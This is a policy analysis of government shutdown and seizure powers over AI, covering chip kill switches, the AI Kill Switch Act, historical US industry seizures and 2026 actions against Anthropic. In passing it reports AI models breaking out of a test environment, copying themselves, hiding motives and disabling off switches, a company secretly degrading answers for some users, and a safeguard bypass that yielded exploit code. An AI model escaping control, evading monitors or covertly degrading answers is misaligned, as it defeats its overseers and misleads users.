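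Nvidia replied within a week in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He denied that its chips had any of these and argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and hostile states. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip designed so that the US government would hold spare keys. Researchers found flaws in that chip. Reber saw no such problem with features that find a lost phone, because they are optional software that the user controls.

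Nvidia's later software was at first on the acceptable side of that line. In December 2025 the company announced an optional tool that let data-centre owners monitor their chips' location, power use and workload. Nvidia described it as read-only, meaning that it couldn't change how the chips worked. But *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 Nvidia was making foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips were. Location reporting had become compulsory for these customers before Congress passed any law requiring it.

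The company's technical objections had also weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't confirm his account.

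This supports the worry that a voluntary feature can become compulsory. It doesn't show that location reporting leads to shutdown, and Nvidia has a strong commercial reason not to add an off switch. Foreign customers who accept a location check may not buy chips that Washington can switch off, and Beijing was already suspicious when Nvidia denied having any such feature. But because Nvidia controls the firmware on most of the industry's chips, a government that wanted an off switch would need only Nvidia's cooperation to reach them.

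### The AI Kill Switch Act

A separate bill would let the government order a shutdown without requiring any changes to chips. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* connects the bill to that break-in, but the drafters' copy is dated 13 July, so the break-in probably helped the sponsors promote a bill they had already written.

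The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could change both definitions by rule every year.

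The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown, acting through the director of CISA, which is part of that department. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but wouldn't need their consent. One of these things must have happened outside structured testing:

- Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
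- The system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator hadn't intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second ground requires harm. The third could cover a model that briefly hid a harmless action from a monitoring program, and the fourth could cover many ordinary malfunctions. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out closing a whole company over a trivial fault. But an official who wanted to act against a particular company could probably find a reason to do so.

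It isn't clear whether the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified. The bill excludes testing, and OpenAI's models were being tested. But the bill defines such testing as happening in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs.

A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. The maximum fine is almost 15 times the average daily AI revenue of a company that only just met the revenue threshold. But a company with more than $7.3 billion a year in AI revenue would bring in more than that on an average day. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, which might worry a large company more than the fine would.

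The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. If the department didn't answer, the request would be denied. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The secretary would have to send Congress a report explaining the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and no expiration date for the order.

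PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* still listed the bill as in committee in late August. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of what happens to businesses that depend on a model if the government shuts it down. The bill would require the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but it doesn't repeat that requirement for issuing an order.

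### Who should hold the switch?

The strongest argument for a shutdown power is that a model could escape its developer's control. Semafor reports that models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch. A company might delay shutting down a model because doing so would cost it money or embarrass it, or because its staff misjudged the danger, as OpenAI's staff did in the Hugging Face case. Officials with a prepared procedure could act within hours, and the company would know in advance what it had to do.

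The AI Kill Switch Act would help least in the worst version of this emergency, where a model has copied itself onto strangers' computers, because its developer's switch wouldn't reach the copies. A chip licence could stop them if they were running on chips that enforced it, but with a 30-day licence, a copy might run for weeks first. A one-day licence would stop copies much sooner, but every data centre would then depend on the licensing server working every day.

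A licence would also give its issuer great power over everyone who needed one. The issuer could fail to renew it without proving that anything had gone wrong. It could blame a technical fault, or renew one company's licence promptly and keep a rival waiting. A company that knew this might agree to a military contract it would otherwise refuse, even if no official openly threatened it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, there would at least be an order with a stated ground, and the company could complain to a court.

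Anyone who stole the signing key could do the same damage. The Salt Typhoon hackers mostly stole information from telephone companies, but hackers with this key might be able to stop hospitals' AI services or a rival country's research. Splitting the key among several holders could reduce both risks, though it would make a quick shutdown harder.

The US government already has other ways to shut down AI models, which limits how much a chip switch would add to a security takeover. A large American company will usually obey a legal order, and in June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department was enough to make Anthropic switch off two models. Officials can also have a data centre's electricity cut off. A chip switch would matter most if a company kept its models running while it fought an order in court, because the government could then stop them without waiting for a ruling.

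An off switch wouldn't let the government run the models itself or make engineers work for it. Location reports alone would give it even less power, because American agencies already know where the largest domestic data centres are. The danger grows when firmware can stop the chip from working and someone outside the company holds the key, so a ban on these licence locks would do more to prevent a takeover than a ban on location checks.

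## How well did governments seize industries in past emergencies?

An off switch can stop an AI company's work, but a government that wants the work to continue under its own orders has to run the company. American presidents have temporarily taken over and run private businesses many times, without buying them, usually to end or prevent a strike. *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes* (Blackman, 1967) lists 71 such seizures and examines how officials enforced contested rulings in 49 of them. President Truman took over 28 industrial properties between April 1945 and August 1946, according to the Independent Institute, and some of these were whole industries.

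If civilian regulation makes an industry easier to take over, the effect should be visible in the railroads, which the federal government had been regulating for thirty years by 1917.

### The railroads, 1917–1920

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to stop railroads from overcharging and playing favourites. Dixon (1922) writes in *Railroads and Government* that the commission achieved little in its first two decades, because the law was weak and judges resented it. In 1906 Congress let the commission set future rates, and standard accounting rules followed. The Commercial & Financial Chronicle (1918) shows that by 1917 all but the smallest railroads had to report their earnings to the commission every month.

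The legal power to seize the railroads came from an Army funding act that Congress passed in August 1916, not from this regulation. The act let the president take over any transportation system in wartime.

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the railroads first tried to coordinate their traffic voluntarily. Cunningham (1929), in *Transportation*, explains that this failed because freight jammed the lines to the Atlantic ports, the companies couldn't borrow enough for new equipment, their workers were threatening to strike, and cooperation between competitors may have broken antitrust law. The companies were short of money partly because the Interstate Commerce Commission had been reluctant to let them raise rates as their costs rose, so civilian regulation helped cause the crisis that led to the government takeover. AI reporting rules are unlikely to do the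 same, since they don't control prices.

President Wilson issued a proclamation taking over the railroads on 26 December 1917, and it took effect at noon two days later. Under its terms, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Northern Pac. Ry. Co. v. North Dakota* (1919), the government counted as being in possession from that moment "without further act or notice", so nobody had to occupy a station. Railroad officials continued in their roles until the new Director General of Railroads, William McAdoo, told them otherwise.

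McAdoo ran the railroads while serving as Treasury secretary, so they were under civilian control, though for a military purpose. In his *Report to the President* (1918), he counted 2,905 companies with 1.7 million employees. He split the network into seven regions and put an experienced railway executive in charge of each. They had to give up their company posts because, he wrote, "no man can serve two masters". He chose Charles Prouty, a former member of the Interstate Commerce Commission, to run accounting.

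The commission's records were most useful for working out what to pay the owners. Wilson, in *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems*, promised to ask Congress to guarantee each railroad its average net income for the three years before 30 June 1917. He could be that specific because the commission had the figures. The U.S. Congress' *Railway Administration Act* (1918), passed twelve weeks after the takeover, turned the promise into a formula:

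maximum yearly payment = operating income for the three years to 30 June 1917 ÷ 3

The commission calculated and certified the average for each company, and that figure was final for the purpose of the agreement. If the average was plainly unfair, for instance because a railroad had been in receivership, the president could agree to a different amount. Companies that couldn't reach an agreement went before referees appointed by the commission, and then to the Court of Claims. The formula was fairly generous because war orders from the Allies had made the later part of that period unusually profitable.

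The commission lost power because the president could now change rates by filing them with it. It could hold a hearing afterwards but couldn't suspend the new rates in the meantime. In the 1919 case, the Supreme Court held that federal rates overrode state ones, even for journeys within a single state. The parties disputed what the law meant, but not Congress's power to pass it.

Federal control of the railroads worked as a way of moving freight. Cunningham reports that the congestion eased within a few months and that the railroads carried more in 1918 than in any earlier year. Dixon considered the first year "on the whole a success" but the second unsatisfactory, because everyone was waiting for Congress to decide what came next.

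Government control of the railroads was also expensive. The Director General later estimated, according to Time, that costs had exceeded receipts by $1,123.5 million over 26 months. The government spent another $536 million guaranteeing the railroad companies' earnings for six months after returning the railroads. The companies wanted a further $768 million in compensation for poor maintenance.

The 1918 act required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of the president's proclaiming a peace treaty. This limit was weaker than it looked, because the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles and the United States didn't make peace with Germany until late 1921. Federal control could legally have lasted into 1923. Congress passed another law, and the owners got their railroads back on 1 March 1920, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. The commission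 ended up with more power than it had before the war.

### The steel mills, 1952

During the Korean War, steelworkers announced a national strike that would begin at 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills.

Very little changed inside the mills. Sawyer made the company presidents "operating managers for the United States", and their staff went on collecting money and paying bills. The companies could even pay dividends. The main difference was that Sawyer could now set wages and working conditions.

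The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day. The Supreme Court heard the case on 12 May and struck down the seizure on 2 June, by six votes to three. By then the government had held the mills for about eight weeks. The steelworkers went on strike after the ruling.

The opinions in FindLaw's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* are based mostly on what Congress had done. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that the president's power had to come from a statute or the Constitution. No statute authorised this seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants to prevent strikes when it wrote a new labour law in 1947. Black also rejected the argument that a commander in chief may take private property to keep factories running, calling that "a job for the Nation's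 lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

The government had a lawful way to seize some property under the Defense Production Act, but it hadn't met the conditions, and it called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Truman had a prepared procedure and bypassed it, which counts against the view that a prepared government will behave better in an emergency.

### Jackson's three categories

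American lawyers now judge presidential power mainly by the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. He sorted a president's actions by their relation to the will of Congress:

1. Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, and a challenger has a heavy burden of persuasion.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.
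3. The action conflicts with what Congress wants. The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress can't take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. The seizure of an AI lab today would be harder to classify. Congress let the Defense Production Act's seizure power lapse in the 1950s, though the Pentagon still threatened to use what remains of the act against Anthropic in 2026. The Selective Service Act still allows a president to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. If the lab had not refused such an order, its seizure would probably fall in Jackson's "zone of twilight," and a judge would have to rule on it during a frightening emergency.

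A civilian oversight law could make a takeover legally harder. If Congress considered and rejected a power to seize labs while creating an AI regulator, the companies could argue that a later seizure belonged in the third category, as the steel companies did with the 1947 law.

### When managers or workers resisted

The steel presidents protested but kept the furnaces going. Sewell Avery, the head of Montgomery Ward, did not cooperate. In 1944 he defied a National War Labor Board order to renew a union contract at the company, which sold goods by mail order and through 600 stores. On 25 April Roosevelt told the commerce secretary to take over its Chicago operations. Waxman and Weitzman (2020) recount in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* that Avery wouldn't leave his office, so two soldiers carried him out on 27 April.

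Photographs of soldiers carrying the elderly Avery appeared on front pages across the country, and about 60% of Americans told Gallup that the seizure was a mistake. Avery went on managing most of the business by telephone, and the government gave the company back in less than two weeks. The military hadn't wanted the job, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson had pleaded with Roosevelt not to send soldiers to work as shop clerks.

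Roosevelt's lawyers also had to show that a retailer counted as a war plant. The Smith–Connally Act of 1943 let the president seize facilities equipped for manufacturing, production or mining that could help the war effort. Attorney General Francis Biddle pointed out that Montgomery Ward had asked the War Production Board for priority access to scarce supplies, and had received tens of thousands of priority and preference ratings. The company had claimed to be essential to gain this access, and Biddle used that against it. Of all these cases, this is the closest to commandeering, because records from a civilian supply office helped to justify a seizure that had nothing to do with supplies. If AI companies tell Washington that the country badly needs their models, those statements may help to justify a seizure in the same way.

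Montgomery Ward's Detroit workers went on strike in December 1944, and the government seized the company's operations in nine cities. Nobody carried Avery out this time, and Preis (1945), a Trotskyist journalist who wanted harsher treatment of him, complained that he was declaring "I'm still in charge" and that his managers refused to help the Army run the business. A district judge ruled against the government, but an appeals court reversed him, holding that "production" included handling and transporting goods. The government returned the business in October 1945, one minute before midnight on the day before its reply to the Supreme Court was due. The justices then set aside the appeals ruling because there was nothing left to decide.

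In the coal mines, the resistance came from the workers. Roosevelt seized the mines on 1 May 1943 during a miners' strike, before the Smith–Connally Act existed. His interior secretary, Harold Ickes, made the mine managers government agents and had the American flag flown over the pits. The miners went back to work, then struck again in June. Congress responded by passing the act, which the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front* traces to the coal strike. The seizure was improvised, but within two months Congress had created a power that looked permanent, which fits Leicht's warning about laws passed in reaction to a shock. The government returned the mines in October and seized them again in November after another strike.

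Truman took over the soft-coal mines in May 1946 under the same act. He got the miners back to work by signing a contract with their union that included a health and pension fund, which the owners had resisted. When the union's leader, John L. Lewis, tried to end the contract that November, a judge ordered him to hold off. The miners walked out anyway, and the judge fined the union $3.5 million. The Supreme Court upheld the contempt finding in 1947 but reduced the fine to $700,000 on condition that the union complied. The government had to give up the mines on 30 June, when its power to operate seized plants expired.

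### What the cases have in common

| Case | Earlier regulation | Legal basis | From order to formal control | Existing managers | In court | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917 | Rates, accounts, monthly reports | Army funding act of 1916 | 2 days | Kept, many as federal officials | Government won on rates | 26 months |
| Coal, 1943 | Price controls | War powers, later the Smith–Connally Act | Same day | Kept as government agents | One mine later won compensation | About 5 months, then a second seizure |
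| Montgomery Ward, April 1944 | Labour orders, supply priorities | Smith–Connally Act and war powers | 2 days | Chairman removed, but still managing by telephone | No final ruling | About 2 weeks |
| Montgomery Ward, December 1944 | As above | As above | About 1 day | Reportedly refused to cooperate | Lost, won on appeal, then moot | Almost 10 months |
| Coal, 1946 | Price controls | Smith–Connally Act | About 1 day | Kept | Government won against the union | 13 months |
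| Steel, 1952 | Price and wage controls | None that the court accepted | Hours | Kept as government managers | Struck down | About 8 weeks |

The table does not support the idea that regulation speeds up a seizure. Governments took formal control in two days at most, whether they had thirty years of accounts or almost nothing. Taking possession on paper is quick when the same people keep doing the same work. The delays came before the order, as in 1917, when Wilson waited almost nine months after the United States entered the war.

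Regulation did more to make a seizure last. The commission's figures let Wilson tell investors what they would be paid, which gave them much less reason to fight him. In the steel case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the damage to the companies would be hard or impossible to measure. That helped the companies, because courts are less willing to block a seizure when money can make up for it later. In the earlier model, good records can both raise the chance that a takeover succeeds and reduce the harm to the owners.

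Congress or the president, rather than regulators, set the end dates for seizures. Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9438* (1944) promised to return Montgomery Ward within 60 days after its productive efficiency recovered. But Truman's steel order let Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer choose the date. Justice Felix Frankfurter counted at least 16 laws since 1916 that let the executive seize businesses, and Congress had attached limits to every one.

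Whether the government had a declared war or a seizure law behind it explains the outcomes better than regulation does. With either one, it usually kept control for as long as it wanted. Truman had neither in 1952, and he lost. The coal seizure of May 1943 shows that a declared war could be enough for a while without a specific statute.

These are six famous seizures out of at least 71, so the pattern could partly reflect which ones people remember. The railroads were both the most regulated industry and the one with the clearest seizure law, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of regulation from the effect of the law. Regulation also sometimes supplies the legal authority, as it did for radio in 1917 through the terms of station licences.

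### Why an AI lab is a different kind of prize

Every seizure that went smoothly depended on people who already worked in the seized business. An AI lab would depend on them even more, because a few hundred researchers could halt work, as the striking miners did, and they could do it by taking jobs elsewhere. A president could offer them money or appeal to their patriotism. He could also keep the chief executive on as a government manager, which worked with the steel presidents but would have failed with Avery.

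Much of the hardware an AI lab uses belongs to cloud companies. A government that occupied the lab's offices would get its cloud contracts but not the data centers, so it would also have to give orders to the cloud companies. There are only a few of these companies, and they have a lot of government business to lose.

The railroad formula would also work badly. Suppose a lab lost $5 billion in one year, lost $3 billion in the next, and earned $2 billion in the third. Its three-year average is a loss of $2 billion, so its owners would get nothing under the formula, even if investors had just valued the company at hundreds of billions. These figures are invented, but a fast-growing company will often look worthless by this measure. Officials would need something like the 1918 act's exception for unusual cases, and the owners would have strong reason to sue.

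The biggest difference is that officials can copy a model. When the steel companies won in June 1952, they got back the same mills they had lost in April. Eight weeks would be ample time for the government to copy an AI lab's weights, and a court order to return the lab wouldn't remove those copies unless the court also ordered officials to delete them and they obeyed. An end date protected railroad owners because the government had to give up the railroads to return them.

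## What happened when the US government acted against Anthropic in 2026?

In 2026, two US departments tried to force Anthropic to do things it had refused to do. The Pentagon wanted it to drop two limits on military use of its model Claude, and the Commerce Department wanted it to take two new models off the market. Neither episode was a security takeover, and the US government has never seized an AI lab. But these episodes are the best evidence of the tools officials use against a frontier developer when they have no AI regulator to work through.

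### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it also signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic let military users do more with Claude than the public could, including analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations. But it never allowed them to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

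These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained by email that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

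Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the two limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger and the other as indispensable.

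The threat to use the Defense Production Act came closer to a takeover, because officials would have overridden the company's decision about how the military could use its model. It is uncertain whether the act would allow this. Its best-known power lets the government have its orders filled first, but this dispute was about the terms of sale. The Biden administration had used the same act to require reports on compute, but Hegseth didn't need those reports to threaten Anthropic, because his department was already using its model.

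Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin granted an early injunction and then ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government's case relied entirely on a four-page memorandum, which officials had written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify.

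The memorandum relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude after the military installed it. The government abandoned that claim in court and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand and broken the procurement law. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, telling the company, "we are very close here".

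The case in Washington concerned the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under that law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job.

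The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk of the kind the law covers (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

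The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about its own purchases. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. But Thayer's argument doesn't explain why a company that makes uniforms should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

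On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the court acts.

The Pentagon got its information from its own negotiations and from what Amodei had published. Its leverage came from the money that agencies and contractors spend on AI. No civilian AI regulator contributed anything. The security vetting, the closest thing to an oversight file, helped Anthropic, because Lin cited it as evidence that the Pentagon had seen no danger in the two limits before the dispute.

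### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, while Fable 5 was available to everyone. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to block requests that looked like hacking.

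Researchers at Amazon found a way around them and got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that ended with a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

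The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. From then on, the company needed a licence to give access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that officials gave the company about 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

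The administration gave several reasons. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote in the letter about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An official told Axios that Anthropic had refused to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown that the bypass could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. These reasons could all be true, because a bypass is more dangerous if foreign spies can use it before American networks are ready.

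Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. In its tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit, even Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

Negotiations lasted more than two weeks. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also caused more refusals of harmless requests. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which sounds broader than fixing one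 bypass.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company, confidentially, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. The US government had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

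Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, an export regulation, covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals from every country and didn't explain which military uses the models made possible.
- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

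Four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the second law requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Even if both provisions apply, the government has to show that using a model remotely counts as an export. Under the regulations, a company can export technology by sending it abroad or by releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". But when someone in Paris asks Fable a question, the model's weights stay on the server and the user receives only the answer.

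The bureau's own past statements count against it. In 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government could reply that users can "distil" a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training a rival on the answers, which Anthropic itself accuses Chinese labs of doing. Harvard Law Review responds that an engineer can also laboriously work out an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but giving a foreigner that version still isn't a deemed export.

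Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is somewhat kinder to the government. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things that officials might be trying to control:

1. The weights fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them. A ban on sharing them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the bypass.
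2. Dangerous answers could count as technology, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items.
3. All use of the model is the hardest to justify. The government would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which was exactly what Anthropic disputed.

In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the House thought existing law didn't cover such use. That's good evidence but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to clarify what existing law already covers.

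The first lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which argued on 23 June that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great national importance. The government withdrew the controls a week later. The order had lasted 18 days, whereas the steel companies waited about eight weeks for the Supreme Court's ruling in 1952.

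### What came from civilian oversight?

| | Pentagon designation | Defense Production Act threat | June export order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Negotiations, articles and interviews | The Pentagon's own use of Claude | Amazon's warning, perhaps CAISI's tests |
| Authority | Two procurement laws | A 1950 law, never invoked | Export-control law |
| Means of control | Lost government and contractor business | A legal order to supply Claude | Threat of penalties, with Anthropic switching off the models |
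| Help from civilian AI oversight | None known | None known | Possibly information |

The role of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is uncertain. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said the job belonged to another part of the department and named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

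If CAISI's tests did support the order, this was a case of commandeering inside a single department. But Kessler did not say that CAISI had found Fable dangerous. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. Anthropic says CAISI later called the safeguards extraordinarily strong. The speed of the order also suggests that Amazon's warning mattered more than CAISI's tests.

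CAISI's role is clearer in the lifting of the controls. It tested the old and new safeguards, which probably helped officials justify the decision. A government with its own testers can end a restriction more easily because it doesn't have to take the company's word that the problem is fixed.

The June order applied the existing export control system to two AI models. That system is permanent and run by a civilian department, with a specialist bureau, a licensing procedure, penalties and a way to give orders by private letter. Many critics called the order improvised, but only the way officials used the system was improvised.

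This supports the general objection that governments will repurpose existing systems in a crisis. It is much weaker evidence against AI oversight in particular, because the government had export controls whether or not it also had an AI regulator. Because those controls already existed, the June order is also weak evidence of what officials would do without a prepared system.

The order also led to more oversight. As the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised to provide staff to work beside government testers, computing power for their research and quick warnings about serious bypasses. Some of this continued existing cooperation. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Commerce's letter of 26 June, which also mentions a commitment to work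 with the government on "releases".

Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in Executive Order 14409. That path is officially voluntary, but a company that declines it now has to consider that it might receive an export letter. Here, coercion came first and gave the government more access to the company, whereas the objection is that oversight will make coercion easier.

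### The case for a statute

Dean Ball and Rozenshtein both conclude that Congress should write standards and a process into law. Ball argues on Hyperdimensional that Anthropic had good reason on paper to think it could release Fable. Sacks had played down the dangers of Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview, then praised OpenAI for widely releasing a model he considered similar. The executive order of 2 June explicitly did not require a licence, and its voluntary testing programme wasn't yet running.

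Ball still thinks Anthropic was naive to rely on this while it was fighting the Pentagon. In his view, every frontier developer now needs explicit government approval, whatever the official policy is.

Ball's main argument is that politicians are suited to some decisions but not others. When Fable came out, Anthropic secretly made its answers worse for some users doing advanced AI research, then quickly backed down after complaints. Ball thinks politics can handle such a case because it is a question of fairness. Judging how dangerous a bypass is takes time and technical knowledge, and in June busy officials who already disliked the company had to make that judgement. He wants private expert bodies to make such judgements under public supervision, an idea he takes from the scholar Gillian Hadfield.

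Rozenshtein thinks the June order had a more plausible legal basis than the supply-chain designation, but he calls the letter "standardless". He argues that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must say when and how it may do so.

Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, adds that the government needs someone credible to check a company's claims, or else results depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". Amazon had several interests because it invests in Anthropic, supplies its computing power and competes with it.

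Two days before the letter, Amodei had proposed letting the government block a release only if an outside assessment found an unacceptable risk. The Decoder reports that he thought transparency laws were no longer enough and cited Mythos Preview as evidence. The Commerce Department published no such finding from an outside assessment in June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

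The Pentagon dispute weakens the case for a statute. Congress had already defined a supply-chain risk and set out a procedure for designating one. Officials conceded in court to making procedural errors, but Anthropic still waited six months for a final ruling in California. Even then, the Pentagon kept its designation under the other law. An AI statute would have the same weakness if officials could ignore its standards and send an export letter instead, so Congress would have to restrict the older powers as well.

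A statute could still be much better than what happened in June, since even the loosely worded AI Kill Switch Act requires a stated ground and allows an appeal.

### The case that officials will abuse any power

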